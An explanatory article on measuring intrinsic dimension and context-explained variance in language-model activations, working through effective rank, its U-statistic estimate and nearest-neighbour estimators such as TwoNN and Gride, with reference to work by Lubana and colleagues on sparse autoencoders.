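# Intrinsic dimension and context-explained variance in language-model activations

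## Activation sequences and the two questions asked of them

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an activation. Intrinsic dimension and context-explained variance are statistics that describe the sequence of activations a text produces at one layer. Intrinsic dimension, in one of its two senses, is the number of directions that activations at a given token position occupy across many texts. Context-explained variance is the share of an activation's variation that a weighted sum of the earlier activations in the same text can reproduce.

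Intrinsic dimension and context-explained variance are both used in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) used the two together to test whether tools that treat each token separately miss structure that runs across tokens. They concluded that the most popular of those tools do.

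### What an activation is

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's computation as a running sum. The model first looks up a starting vector for each token. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. After the last layer, the model turns each vector into scores for the possible next tokens. A token's activation at layer 12 is therefore its starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added to it.

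Much of what the layers add to a token's vector is information from other tokens, which the attention component in each layer copies in. In models that generate text from left to right, those other tokens all come earlier. The word "bank" therefore starts from the same vector in every text but has a different activation after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans. Elhage and colleagues believe that a model often sets aside some directions of its activations for information about other tokens. If so, neighbouring activations should overlap, though the architecture alone does not determine how much.

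They also point out that the individual coordinates of an activation have no special status. If we rotated the whole space and the model's weights to match, the model would behave the same way. A sensible statistic of activations should therefore be unchanged by such a rotation. Lengths, angles and projections all meet this requirement, and both measures are based on them.

### Two ways to cut the array

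Running B texts of T tokens each through a model and keeping the activations of one layer gives an array of size B × T × D. D, the ambient dimension, is the length of each activation, and x_t is the activation at position t. Lubana and colleagues often call the position "time". With D = 2,304, a thousand texts of 500 tokens give half a million activations, or about 1.15 billion numbers.

A toy array with three texts, three positions and D = 3 is small enough to print:

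| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Text B | (2, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 2, −2) |
| Text C | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (2, −2, −1) |

Lubana and colleagues measure intrinsic dimension over a column, which holds the activations of many texts at the same position. Context-explained variance uses projections along a row, which holds the activations of one text in order.

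The mean of a column is the coordinate-by-coordinate average of its vectors, which is (2, 0, 0) at position 1. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from the mean. At position 1, the first coordinate takes the values 1, 2 and 3, so its variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, and the other two coordinates have variance zero. The total variance of a column is the sum of the variances of its coordinates, which is 2/3 at position 1 and 6 at position 3.

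Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the first column every pair has cosine similarity 1, because all three vectors lie along the first axis. In the third column every pair has cosine similarity 0. The activations at position 1 lie along a single direction, while those at position 3 are spread equally over three. Lubana and colleagues measure this difference by the effective rank, a soft count of directions that they estimate from such cosine similarities.

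The span of a set of vectors is every vector that can be made by scaling them and adding the results. In the row for text A, the first two activations, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), span the plane of all vectors whose third coordinate is zero. The third activation, (2, 1, 2), lies outside that plane. Its projection onto the plane is the nearest point in it, (2, 1, 0), which is the sum of the two earlier activations. The remainder, (0, 0, 2), is perpendicular to the plane, so the squared lengths add up (9 = 5 + 4), and the context, meaning the two earlier activations, accounts for 5/9 of the third activation's squared length, or about 56 percent. Finding the weights in the sum, here 1 and 1, requires already having the third activation, because they come from comparing it with its context.

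Adding vectors to a set can enlarge its span but never shrink it. If text A had contained one more earlier activation outside the plane, the span would have been the whole three-dimensional space, and the context would have accounted for any later activation. The activations of 500 preceding tokens cannot span a 2,304-dimensional space, but their span is still large.

Lubana and colleagues first project the activation x_t of each text onto the span of that text's own context, so each projection uses only one row. They then return to the column, computing the variance of the projections across texts and dividing it by the variance of the activations across texts.

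Intrinsic dimension is computed down a column and context-explained variance along a row, so they are evidence for different things. Suppose we shuffle the third column, so that text A ends with the last activation of text C, and so on. The column's intrinsic dimension stays the same because it contains the same vectors, even though no activation now follows its own context. The projections would generally change, because each activation is now projected onto the span of a different text's earlier activations. A rise in intrinsic dimension along the text therefore reflects how the population of activations differs between positions. It gives no information about whether an activation depends on its own past, which can only be studied using the rows.

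### Stationarity and independence

A sequence is stationary when its statistics do not depend on position. The toy array is not stationary, because its activations use one direction at position 1 and three at position 3. Equal means and total variance at every position would not be enough to make it stationary, since activations could still spread along one axis early in a text and two axes later. Relations between positions must also stay the same throughout the text. For example, if activations ten tokens apart typically have a cosine similarity of 0.3 near the start, they should near the end too. Lubana and colleagues check this by comparing such similarities at different positions.

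Stationarity is easy to confuse with independence, which means that the activation at one position gives no information about the activation at another. If a model drew one random vector at the start of each text and repeated it at every position, the sequence would be stationary, but each activation would determine all the rest. If it instead made a fresh random draw at every position from a distribution that slowly widened, the activations would be independent but not stationary. In the ICLR version of their paper, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) describe existing tools as "implicitly assuming independence (and therefore stationarity)". Independence implies stationarity only if every position also draws from the same distribution, and that added assumption is the one a changing intrinsic dimension would refute.

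### The tools under suspicion

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which usually contains more directions than the activation has coordinates. Training adjusts the dictionary and the rule for choosing weights so that the sum comes close to the original activation while most weights stay at zero. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for a concept that a person can recognise.

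An ordinary SAE processes each activation separately, so it cannot use content that activations share. Lubana and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a sentence that describes a dark-haired boy, his Gryffindor scarf, round glasses, scar and wand, and names him as Harry Potter only at the end. The tokens share a subject, so one would expect their activations to share content too.

To make the worry measurable, they look at the quantity that SAE training minimises. This quantity is the sum, over all tokens, of a reconstruction error and a penalty for using many directions. The penalty has the same form at every position. In Bayesian terms, a penalty corresponds to a prior, which is an assumption about the data made before seeing them. Summing identical penalties corresponds to assuming that the concepts at one position are independent of those at any other, and that the number of concepts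 in an activation follows the same distribution throughout the text.

Lubana and colleagues test each part of that assumption with a different measure. If the number of concepts does not depend on position, they reason, intrinsic dimension should stay level along the text, but they report that it rises. If concepts are independent from token to token, an activation should have no particular tendency to lie in the span of its context, but they report that 500 tokens of context explain up to 80 percent of its variance.

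Inferring concepts from directions is less certain than the arithmetic. The activations in the third column of the toy array use three directions in total, but each activation could consist of a single dictionary direction, a different one in each text. The number of directions used across many texts can therefore differ from the number used in one activation, and an SAE's sparsity penalty applies within one activation.

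To address this gap, Lubana and colleagues built a method that splits each activation into a part predicted from context and a novel part. They called it Temporal Feature Analysis in the November 2025 preprint and Temporal SAE in the ICLR version. *Crosscoding Through Time*, by other researchers, addresses the same gap with temporal crosscoders, which search for features across several token positions. These outperformed both conventional and temporal alternatives on two synthetic tests and on two of four real-world ones.

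### Models and texts

The measurements come from two openly available models. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers, according to the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, the dimensions that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives for the 8B size. Both are small by present standards. Lubana and colleagues trained their SAEs and their own method near the middle of each model, on layer 12 of Gemma and layer 15 of Llama, counting from zero. (One passage of the preprint gives layer 15 for Gemma as well, but the appendix and the discussion of layer choice both give 12.)

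The texts are samples from the Pile, a standard collection for training language models. *The Pile* (2021) describes it as 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources. Lubana and colleagues cite a copy called *Pile Uncopyrighted*, whose maker removed five of the subsets for copyright reasons, including two collections of books and two of subtitles. The remaining text is still varied, and the appendix adds separate measurements for web text, simple stories and computer code. The main curves, which show the growth that Lubana and colleagues describe, run to about 500 tokens. The Llama report gives 3.94 characters of English per token for its tokenizer, so 500 tokens is close to 2,000 characters, or roughly a page of print.

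### Two quantities under one name

Most work on language models still uses "intrinsic dimension" in its older sense of manifold dimension, which is the number of independent ways to move from a point while staying on the curved surface where the data lie. Researchers estimate it from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applies two such estimators to six models, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) examines three estimators, all of this kind. Lubana and colleagues invite confusion because their main text refers to the dimensionality of the underlying manifold, but the formula in their appendix estimates the effective rank, which doesn't use nearest-neighbour distances or measure manifold dimension.

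Manifold dimension can be lower or higher than effective rank. Points spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin have manifold dimension 1, since a single angle fixes each of them, but their effective rank is 2 because their energy is split equally between the two directions of the plane. A long, thin cloud in three-dimensional space has manifold dimension 3, because a point inside it can move in any direction. If the cloud is centred on the origin, nearly all its energy lies along its long axis, and its effective rank is close to 1.

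## Effective rank: counting the directions in use

The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions in their span. Rank is not very informative about activations, because it counts every direction equally, however slightly the vectors extend along it. For example, 3,000 activations from Gemma-2-2B would have the maximum rank of 2,304 if they varied even slightly along every direction. Effective rank instead weights each direction according to how much of the activations' length lies along it.

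### Definition

Lubana and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so that a text with an unusually long activation has no more influence than any other. In what follows, x stands for an activation at position t after this scaling. The second-moment matrix is

C_t = E[x xᵀ],

where E means the average over texts. C_t has D rows and D columns, and its entry in row i and column j is the average product of coordinates i and j. The diagonal entries are the average squared coordinates. Their sum, the trace tr(C_t), is the average squared length of x, which is 1.

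The entries of C_t depend on the choice of axes, and for one choice of perpendicular axes every off-diagonal entry is zero. The numbers left on the diagonal are the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_D. Each eigenvalue is the average squared component of x along its axis, which is the share of the energy (squared length) that this axis carries. The effective rank is

(λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²) = 1 / tr(C_t²).

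The two sides agree because the eigenvalues add up to 1 and squaring a matrix squares its eigenvalues. If the activations have equal energy along k directions and none along the others, k eigenvalues equal 1/k, their squares add up to 1/k, and the effective rank is k.

In the toy array, the effective rank is 1 at position 1 and 3 at position 3. At position 2, the three scaled activations have a third of their energy on the first axis and two thirds on the second, so the effective rank is 1/(1/9 + 4/9) = 1.8.

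Neuroscientists call this quantity the participation ratio. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that a tiny extra eigenvalue raises the ordinary rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio. They also cite a finding that if the participation ratio is n, the n largest eigenvalues typically account for 70 to 80 percent of the variance.

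That rule of thumb fails when one direction dominates. Suppose one eigenvalue is 0.5 and fifty others are 0.01 each. The squares add up to 0.25 + 0.005 = 0.255, so the effective rank is about 3.9, yet the four largest eigenvalues hold only 53 percent of the energy. If we remove the dominant direction, fifty equal eigenvalues remain and the effective rank rises to 50. Squaring gives the largest eigenvalue heavy weight, so the effective rank can be low even when much of the variation is spread across many weaker directions.

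### An estimate from pairs of texts

We can estimate the effective rank without computing any eigenvalues. Let x and y be the scaled activations of two independently chosen texts at the same position. Since both have length 1, their cosine similarity is simply xᵀy, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The average of its square turns out to be tr(C_t²), in four steps:

1. The order of the vectors in xᵀy does not matter, so (xᵀy)² = (xᵀy)(yᵀx) = xᵀ(y yᵀ)x.
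2. This is a single number, so it equals its own trace. Inside a trace we may move the last factor to the front, which gives tr(x xᵀ y yᵀ).
3. Averaging over both texts gives tr(E[x xᵀ] E[y yᵀ]), because for independent quantities the average of a product is the product of the averages.
4. Both averages are C_t, so the result is tr(C_t²).

The evenly spread case makes this plausible. If every activation lies along one of k perpendicular axes, chosen at random, two activations share an axis with probability 1/k. Their squared cosine similarity is 1 if they share an axis and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1/k.

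For a sample of M texts, let G be the M × M matrix of all their cosine similarities. The sum of its squared entries is ||G||_F², the squared Frobenius norm. M of those entries lie on the diagonal, where each activation meets itself, and they all equal 1. The other M² − M entries compare distinct texts. Their mean square is (||G||_F² − M)/(M² − M), and turning this upside down gives the estimate that Lubana and colleagues use:

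(M² − M) / (||G||_F² − M).

They call it the U-statistic. In general, a U-statistic is an average of a function over all sets of distinct members of a sample, and the U stands for "unbiased".

Leaving out the diagonal makes a large difference in small samples. For example, suppose three activations have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The squares are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, which add up to 0.14, and each pair appears twice in G, so the off-diagonal total is 0.28. The U-statistic estimate is 6/0.28, or about 21. The plug-in formula M²/||G||_F², which keeps the diagonal, gives 9/3.28, or about 2.7. This is the exact effective rank of those three vectors, which cannot exceed 3, whereas the U-statistic estimates the effective rank of the population from which the three texts came.

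An estimate of 21 from three texts is very rough. At position 3 of the toy array, all three pairs are perpendicular, so the denominator is zero and the estimate is infinite, even though the space has only three dimensions. The method needs many independent texts. If a sample of 1,000 texts contained 500 documents twice each, every activation would be compared with an exact copy of itself off the diagonal, and a true effective rank of 100 would be estimated at about 91.

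### Bias in small samples

Chun and colleagues study the plug-in estimate in the setting of neuroscience, where an experimenter shows P stimuli to an animal and records Q of its neurons. For the participation ratio of the resulting P × Q matrix they derive the approximation

1/naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true.

The formula assumes that P, Q and the true value are large, and that overall response strength is similar across stimuli and across neurons. The reciprocal of the plug-in estimate is the sum of the reciprocals of these three quantities, so the smallest has the most influence. With a true value of 100, an unlimited number of neurons and 100 stimuli, the estimate is about 50. It rises to 91 with 1,000 stimuli and 99 with 10,000.

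The bias also makes differences in dimension look smaller. If the true dimension rises from 90 to 120, an increase of a third, plug-in estimates from 100 texts rise only from 47 to 55, or about 15 percent. A study could miss a real difference between two positions or two layers because it used too few texts.

The cause is that the plug-in formula averages products over all pairs of stimuli and all pairs of neurons, including pairs in which the same stimulus or neuron appears twice. Those terms are larger than the rest on average, and their share shrinks only as the sample grows. Chun and colleagues propose averaging only over distinct stimuli and distinct neurons.

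Their estimator also subtracts the mean response, which takes more terms. Write k(x, y) for the sum of products of matching coordinates of two responses, divided by the number of neurons. The estimate is A/B, where

A = E[k(x,x)]² − 2 E[k(x,x)] E[k(x,y)] + E[k(x,y)]²

B = E[k(x,y)²] − 2 E[k(x,z) k(z,y)] + E[k(x,y)]².

A is the squared total variance, and B is the sum of the squared eigenvalues after centring. Different index letters stand for different stimuli. Each term is a product of two k values, and the estimator averages this product over sets of up to four distinct stimuli and over pairs of distinct neurons, one for each k value. Keeping only the first term of each line gives the uncentred version. For activations of length 1, with no correction for the choice of neurons, that version reduces exactly to the formula of Lubana and colleagues.

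Chun and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated responses with a true dimension of 50, generated from 50 hidden factors plus noise with a variance of 0.2. They varied the number of stimuli with the number of neurons fixed at 100, then varied the number of neurons with the number of stimuli fixed at 200. Their estimates stayed close to 50 over a wide range, with a small bias at the smallest sizes. With 200 stimuli and 100 neurons, the approximation above gives a plug-in estimate of only about 29.

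They then applied it to a Llama 3 base model whose activations have 4,096 numbers. They used the last-token activations for 483 sentences, each in nine languages from English to Kazakh, and estimated the dimension for each language from random subsets of the sentences. The estimates that corrected for the choice of sentences hardly depended on the size of the subset. Correcting only for the choice of neurons did no better than the plug-in formula, as expected, because the researchers had every neuron. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the plug-in estimate was far too low at every layer, though it kept the broad shape of the curve across layers. Nobody knows the true dimension of Llama's activations, so this test could only show that the corrected estimate is stable.

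The U-statistic of Lubana and colleagues has no 1/P bias, because it omits the diagonal of G. The two estimates even obey an exact relation for activations of length 1:

1/naive = 1/M + (1 − 1/M)/U-statistic.

The 1/Q term also doesn't matter here, because all D of a model's coordinates are available, so there is no larger set of neurons to infer.

In the ICLR version, Lubana and colleagues describe the U-statistic as an unbiased estimator. It is unbiased for the mean squared cosine similarity, but they report the inverse, which is still biased upwards because inverting a noisy estimate raises the result on average. Suppose the true mean square is 0.01, for an effective rank of 100, and that samples give 0.008 or 0.012 equally often. These estimates average 0.01, but their inverses are 125 and about 83, which average about 104.

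This bias is negligible with enough texts. For activations of length 1, Chun and colleagues' leading term for it is 4d(h − 1)/M, where d is the true effective rank and M is the number of texts. The number h equals 1 if every activation has the same average squared cosine with the rest of the population, and is larger otherwise. For d = 100, h = 2 and 1,000 texts, the bias is 0.4. Their variance formula gives a single estimate in the same case a standard deviation of about 6, so random error is a larger concern than bias. Lubana and colleagues mention 10,000 stored activations but do not say how many texts contribute at each position, so the size of this error in their curves is unknown.

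### The effect of the mean

A mean activation far from the origin limits the effective rank, and adding more texts does not remove the limit. If all activations at a position share a common component, any two of them will tend to point in somewhat similar directions. Call their average cosine similarity c. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the mean squared cosine similarity is at least c², and the effective rank is at most 1/c². This limit is 25 when c = 0.2 and 100 when c = 0.1, however varied the activations are in other respects. It applies to the estimate from any sample as well as to the population.

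If the shared mean is the dominant direction in the spectrum with one eigenvalue of 0.5 and fifty of 0.01, then c is 0.5 and the limit is 4, just above the actual effective rank of 3.9. Subtracting the mean raises the effective rank to 50. If the shared component shrinks from 50 to 30 percent of the energy while the rest remains evenly spread over the same fifty directions, the uncentred effective rank rises from 3.9 to 10, but the centred one stays at 50. A rise in uncentred effective rank along a text could therefore come from a shrinking mean, with no change in how the activations vary around it.

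Whether to subtract the mean depends on the purpose. The mean at a given position is the same for every text, so it cannot help to tell texts apart. Chun and colleagues subtract it by default because they want to measure the variation that stimuli cause. They warn that subtracting each response's own average over neurons is a different operation and generally gives a different dimension. A tool for reconstructing whole activations, however, must reproduce the mean too.

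It is unclear whether Lubana and colleagues centred the activations for their published effective-rank curves, because both versions of their paper mention scaling to length 1 but not centring. For context-explained variance, they say that they subtract the mean over texts at the target position. For effective rank, they use a second-moment matrix, which suggests that they kept the mean, since a centred analysis would normally refer to a covariance matrix. But the same formula would apply to activations centred beforehand.

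For Gemma-2-2B on web text, Lubana and colleagues plot U-statistics on an axis from about 90 to 120 in one part of the ICLR appendix and from about 4 to 9 in another. The gaps are similar for simple stories and computer code. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain them, since another plot for layers 8, 12 and 16 covers only the range from about 6 to 10. The higher values correspond to mean squared cosine similarities of about 0.01, and the lower ones to between 0.11 and 0.25.

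Centring in only one of the two analyses could produce such a gap. An average cosine similarity between 0.33 and 0.5 would be enough to keep the uncentred estimate in the lower range. This is only an inference, because Lubana and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy and the written descriptions do not settle it. The paper's code is the natural place to check. Until the gap is explained, the absolute values and any comparisons with effective ranks from other studies deserve little weight.

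Confusingly, the lower values also appear beside a quantity labelled "Effective Rank", which runs into the hundreds and isn't defined in the appendix. It cannot be 1/tr(C_t²) for the same activations with the same preparation, because that is what the U-statistic estimates. Researchers also use the name for other soft counts, such as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, which gives small eigenvalues more weight than the participation ratio does. For the spectrum with one eigenvalue of 0.5 and fifty of 0.01, it gives 14, compared with 3.9 for the participation ratio.

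### From directions to concepts

Before settling on effective rank, Lubana and colleagues tried better-known estimators of intrinsic dimension that rely on distances between neighbouring points. Some took too much computation, and others saturated, which they attribute to unsuitable assumptions, such as that the data obey Euclidean geometry. They do not report the results of these trials. They instead derived a measure from a model of how concepts make up an activation.

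In that model, x = Va. As in an SAE, the columns of V are a dictionary of more than D directions, one for each concept, and the vector a holds their weights. The dictionary stays the same throughout the text, but the distribution of the weights may change with position. If S_t = E[a aᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of the weights, then C_t = V S_t Vᵀ.

The effective rank approximately counts concepts if the dictionary directions are nearly perpendicular and S_t is nearly diagonal (the product of two different concepts' weights averages close to zero). The trace of C_t² is then roughly the sum of e_i², where e_i is the average squared weight of concept i. If k concepts share the energy equally, the effective rank is about k.

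Assuming that the dictionary's directions are perpendicular causes little error at these values. More than D directions cannot all be perpendicular in a D-dimensional space, but random directions are nearly so, with an average squared cosine similarity of about 1/D. For k equally used random directions, the effective rank is then about 1/(1/k + 1/D). In Gemma-2-2B, where D is 2,304, 100 concepts would give an effective rank of 96. The effective rank falls far below the number of concepts only when that number approaches D. For example, 2,304 concepts would give an effective rank of 1,152.

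The assumption about the weights is less likely to hold. Most SAEs allow only zero or positive weights, so the product of two weights can average zero only if the two concepts never occur together. Real concepts do occur together, and the effective rank can then behave unlike a count.

The assumption holds when there are k perpendicular concepts and each activation consists of one of them, drawn at random with equal probability. The eigenvalues are k copies of 1/k, so the effective rank is k. With k = 100, the population has an effective rank of 100, although each activation contains only one concept.

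Now let each activation contain L of the 100 concepts, chosen at random and given equal positive weights. The population still has 100 concepts, but the largest eigenvalue is L/100, and the other 99 eigenvalues split the remaining energy equally.

| Concepts in each activation | Effective rank with the mean kept | Effective rank with the mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 10 | 55 | 99 |
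| 20 | 22 | 99 |
| 50 | 4 | 99 |

With the mean kept, the effective rank falls as the activations become denser, because activations that contain more of the same concepts overlap more. With the mean subtracted, it does not change. If the weights were positive or negative at random, it would stay at 100 in every row, whether or not the mean was subtracted. The effective rank does not rise with the number of concepts in each activation in any of these cases.

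Effective rank describes a population of activations. For a single activation x, the second-moment matrix is x xᵀ, which has one nonzero eigenvalue, so the effective rank is 1 whether the activation contains one concept or fifty. A population in which every activation is the same mixture of fifty concepts also has an effective rank of 1. An SAE's sparsity penalty limits the number of concepts in a single activation. Counting those concepts requires breaking the activation down with a dictionary, which the U-statistic does not use.

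## Manifold dimension and its nearest-neighbour estimators

Effective rank measures how a population of activations spreads over straight axes. Manifold dimension counts the independent directions in which one can move from a point while staying within the set where the activations lie. It is a local property, so bending the set does not change it.

### Pointwise dimension

Draw a ball of radius r around an activation x, and let P(r) be the probability that the activation of a random text falls inside it. If the activations lie along a smooth curve, doubling a small radius doubles P(r). On a surface it quadruples P(r), and on a d-dimensional manifold it multiplies P(r) by 2^d. For small r, then, P(r) is roughly c·r^d, where c depends on how densely the activations are packed around x. The pointwise dimension is the exponent:

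d(x) = limit of log P(r) / log r as r → 0.

The density drops out because log P(r) = log c + d log r. Dividing by log r leaves d + log c / log r, and the last term goes to zero as r does.

Taken literally, this definition gives zero for every language model. As Schulte and Rügamer point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, texts are built from a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many finite texts, and each activation that occurs has positive probability. P(r) never falls below that probability as the ball shrinks, so the limit is zero. A useful estimate for a language model therefore describes how activations spread at some finite distance. In practice, that is the distance between neighbours in the sample, which depends on sample size.

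### Three estimators

The simplest of the estimators in use is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, based on just two distances per point. Let T₁ and T₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let μ = T₂/T₁. Suppose the density is roughly constant out to T₂. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius T₂. A ball with a radius m times smaller has m^(−d) of the volume, so

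P(μ > m) = m^(−d).

It follows that the natural logarithm of μ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The estimate is the inverse of the average log ratio:

TwoNN estimate = 1 / (mean of log μ over all points).

The higher the dimension, the closer the ratio is to 1:

| Dimension | Ratio at the mean log, e^(1/d) | Median ratio, 2^(1/d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
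| 5 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.035 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.007 |

At a dimension of 20, the second neighbour is therefore typically only about 5 percent farther away than the first. A shortcut for estimating the dimension from the median column is to divide log 2 by the log of the median ratio, as *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also describes.

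With N independent ratios, the standard error of the estimated dimension d is about d/√N, or roughly 0.3 for 5,000 activations and a dimension of 20. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, used 5,000 prompts per dataset to keep their estimates stable when they applied TwoNN to the last-token activations of Llama and Mistral models.

Facco and colleagues estimated d by fitting a line instead of taking the plain average. They sorted the ratios, computed for each the fraction F of points with a ratio no larger, and plotted −log(1 − F) against log μ. In theory the plot is a straight line through the origin with slope d. Fitting a line let them leave out the largest tenth of the ratios, which a few isolated points can inflate. (Deleting those ratios from the plain average would raise the estimate by about a third.) In a test with 2,500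 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the full fit gave 6.05 and the trimmed fit gave 22.16. For a uniform 14-dimensional cube, trimming only changed the estimate from 14.09 to 13.91. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, use the trimmed version on language models to decide how much capacity to give each layer.

The maximum-likelihood estimator is older and uses more neighbours. Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived it in 2004 from the same assumption of locally constant density. For a point x with neighbours at distances T₁ to T_k, the estimate is

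d_k(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k/T_j) ]^(−1), with the sum running over j = 1, …, k − 1.

If a point's three nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the log ratios of the largest distance to the other two are 0.105 and 0.051. Their mean is 0.078, and its reciprocal gives a dimension estimate of about 12.8. Using only the nearest two neighbours would give 18.5, so an estimate from a single point is unreliable.

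Levina and Bickel averaged d_k(x) over all points, and then over k from 10 to 20. Because the inverse of a noisy number is too high on average, this procedure overestimates the dimension by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), or 12.5 percent at k = 10. MacKay and Ghahramani later pointed out that one should average the log ratios over all points first and then invert once. With k = 2, that correction gives exactly the TwoNN formula. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply the corrected version in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* to activations they collected while models generated answers to maths problems. If several activations come from the same answer, they are not the independent samples that the estimator requires.

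Gride, short for "generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator", compares two neighbours of any chosen order. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, take μ to be the distance to neighbour n₂ divided by the distance to neighbour n₁, and derive its probability density:

f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(n₂−n₁−1) / [ B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) · μ^((n₂−1)d+1) ].

B is the beta function, a constant once n₁ and n₂ are fixed. The estimate is the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. It has no closed formula, but the likelihood has a single peak, so a computer can find it easily. Setting n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 again gives TwoNN.

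The smaller ball's share of the larger ball's volume is μ^(−d), and on average this share is n₁/n₂. Denti and colleagues usually set n₂ = 2n₁, so the smaller ball has about half the larger ball's volume, and for large n₁ the dimension is close to log 2 / log μ. Increasing n₁ measures the data at a larger scale without discarding any points. Schulte and Rügamer computed Gride for 10,000 prompts at six scales, from neighbours 1 and 2 to neighbours 32 and 64, and averaged the results.

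### Noise, duplicates and scale

When the ratios are this close to 1, small changes in distance greatly affect the estimate. For example, lowering the typical ratio from 1.05 to 1.04 raises the estimate from about 20 to more than 25.

Near-duplicate texts, by contrast, lower the estimate. In a sample of 5,000 activations with a true dimension of 20, the log ratios average 0.05. If 50 of the activations (1%) have a near-copy at a hundredth of the distance to the next neighbour, each of those 50 contributes a log ratio of 4.6 instead of 0.05, and the plain TwoNN estimate falls from 20 to about 10.5. Trimming the largest tenth of the ratios would remove these points, but it would not remove them all if near-copies were much more common. An exact duplicate makes T₁ zero and the ratio undefined.

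Samples that are too regular cause the opposite failure, because TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator both require randomly placed points. If points are evenly spaced around a circle, each point's two nearest neighbours are at the same distance, so every log ratio is zero and the TwoNN estimate is infinite. *IdEst* (2026) shows that on a highly regular sample of a one-dimensional set, TwoNN diverges as the sample grows, and the maximum-likelihood estimator also misses the true value of 1.

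Scale is a harder problem, because a set can have different dimensions at different distances. A sheet of paper looks like a two-dimensional surface from across the room, but under a microscope it is a three-dimensional tangle of fibres. Facco and colleagues simulated 50,000 points on a plane with slight noise in 20 further directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2. Larger subsamples gave higher estimates because neighbouring points were close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them. Facco and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the estimate against subsample size and looking for a plateau.

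Denti and colleagues tested Gride on 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space. The spiral has dimension 1, but they added enough noise to blur it at short range.

| Estimator | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, all 5,000 points | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN, 50 points | 3.54 | 2.68 to 4.68 |
| TwoNN, 5 points | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| Gride, neighbours 100 and 200 | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
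| Gride, neighbours 250 and 500 | 1.560 | 1.557 to 1.562 |
| Gride, neighbours 750 and 1,500 | 0.997 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

Gride is far more precise than TwoNN on a reduced sample, but its intervals account only for random error, and the interval from 1.557 to 1.562 is far from the true value. It is also hard to choose neighbours 750 and 1,500 without already knowing the true dimension. In the same paper, Gride estimates for uniform cubes of up to ten dimensions fall towards 1 as the neighbourhood grows to include most of the sample. A low estimate from very large neighbourhoods is therefore weak evidence of a low dimension.

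### Where manifold dimension and effective rank part

The earlier circle, centred on the origin, has manifold dimension 1 and effective rank 2. If its radius is 1 and it is lifted three units along a third axis, the distances between its points stay the same, so its manifold dimension is still 1. Its effective rank, computed without subtracting the mean, falls to about 1.2 because nine tenths of the energy now lies along the new axis. Subtracting the mean would restore the effective rank to 2, but it never changes a nearest-neighbour estimate.

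A curve can make the gap as wide as the space allows. Consider the points

x(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 50θ, sin 50θ) / √50.

A single angle θ determines all 100 coordinates, so the manifold dimension is 1. Every point has length 1. Averaged over θ, the square of each coordinate is 1/100 and the product of any two different coordinates is 0, so the effective rank is exactly 100.

An estimator can recover the curve's dimension of 1 only if the sample is dense enough. With 10,000 random points, the curve between neighbours is nearly straight. With 100 points, the average gap in θ is about 0.06, and two points that far apart on the curve are almost perpendicular as vectors. Straight-line distance then grows more slowly than distance along the curve, which brings the ratios closer to 1 and makes the estimate too high.

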